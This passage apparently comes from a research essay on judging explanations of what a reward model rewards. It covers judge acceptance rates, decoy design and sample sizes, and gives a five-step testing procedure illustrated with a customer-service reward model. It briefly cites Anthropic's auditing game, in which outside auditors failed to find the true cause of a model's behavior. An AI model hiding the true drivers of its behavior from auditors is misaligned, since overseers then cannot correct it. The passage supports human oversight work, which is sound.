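The judge's approval raises the chance that an explanation is true by only three percentage points. The last row assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the test's, but a property such as length could cause errors in both.

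Nobody appears to have measured how often people accept right and wrong explanations of a reward. For comparison, people who read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning accepted 75% of its right answers to exam questions and 54% of its wrong ones. If 36% of explanations were right and a judge accepted them at those rates, 44% of the accepted explanations would be right.

Warning judges to be careful may not help much. If the warning lowered their endorsements to 55% of true explanations and 42% of false ones, their ability to tell the two apart would hardly change, and 42% of the explanations they endorsed would be true. The share of explanations that are true to begin with also matters. If it were only 10%, two-thirds of the explanations that passed the test would be false.

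Decoys should match the true explanations in length, style and confidence, because absurd decoys would make any judge look good. A true explanation of one of the Ms. Pacman agents that Towers and colleagues trained could serve as a decoy for another agent. An explanation that fails a counterfactual test is less certain to be wrong, because a badly made edit can cause a true explanation to fail. If a judge accepts 80% of true explanations and 70% of decoys, an experimenter would need about 290 judgements of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

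### A procedure for evaluators

These results suggest an order of work for someone who has to decide whether to believe an explanation of a reward signal:

1. **State the claim.** Have a colleague reduce the explanation to one sentence that names a factor and says whether the claim is about what raised the score, what training strengthened or what the system now pursues.
2. **List rivals.** Write down other factors that would fit the same observations, including dull ones such as length.
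3. **Write down predictions that differ.** Find changes for which the claim and its rivals predict different results.
4. **Test.** Make the changes, score the results and record how large the effects are.
5. **Read the narrative.** Only then read the full explanation, and check whether it claims anything the test didn't cover.

Suppose a company's reward model scores customer-service replies, and someone explains that it rewards apologies. The replies that apologise also tend to be longer and to offer refunds. The evaluator might write down these predictions:

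| Change to the reply | If apologies raise the score | If length does | If refund offers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the apology | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Replace the apology with a neutral sentence of the same length | Falls | No change | No change |
| Add a neutral sentence | No change | Rises | No change |
| Replace the refund offer with a neutral sentence of the same length | No change | No change | Falls |

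The obvious test is to delete the apology, but this also shortens the response, so it can't separate the effect of apologies from that of length. An evaluator who had read a persuasive account of why the company values apologies might not test any further. The explanations in more than one column may be partly right.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the support for its steps varies:

| Step | Evidence | Cost |
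|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Only reasoned | A colleague's time |
| List rivals | Mixed trials, in which software supplied the rivals | From no extra time to about two-thirds more per decision |
| Write down predictions that differ | Prediction tests can expose explanations that people rate highly; looking for disagreements between rivals is only reasoned | Some knowledge of the system |
| Test | Good for reward models, where careful editing gave the right result when researchers had strong reason to know it | A way to score new outputs, and time to check the edits |
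| Read the narrative last | Indirect and mixed, from experiments that delayed an AI's advice | People find such designs more complex |

Listing rival explanations is probably harder than the trials suggest. The outside team in Anthropic's auditing game never identified the true cause of the model's behavior. A test can only rule out causes that somebody has thought of, so a second person should add to the list before anyone starts editing.

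In the customer-service example, 100 replies with four changes each would need 400 edits. A language model could make them quickly, but a person who spent one minute checking each edit would need almost seven hours. That is reasonable before retraining a model, but not for every explanation in a report.

Lack of access is often the bigger obstacle. An evaluator may not have the reward model or earlier versions of the trained model, or be able to repeat the training. Someone who can only send messages to the finished model can still do the first three steps, record the explanation as untested, and send the predictions to someone who can check them.
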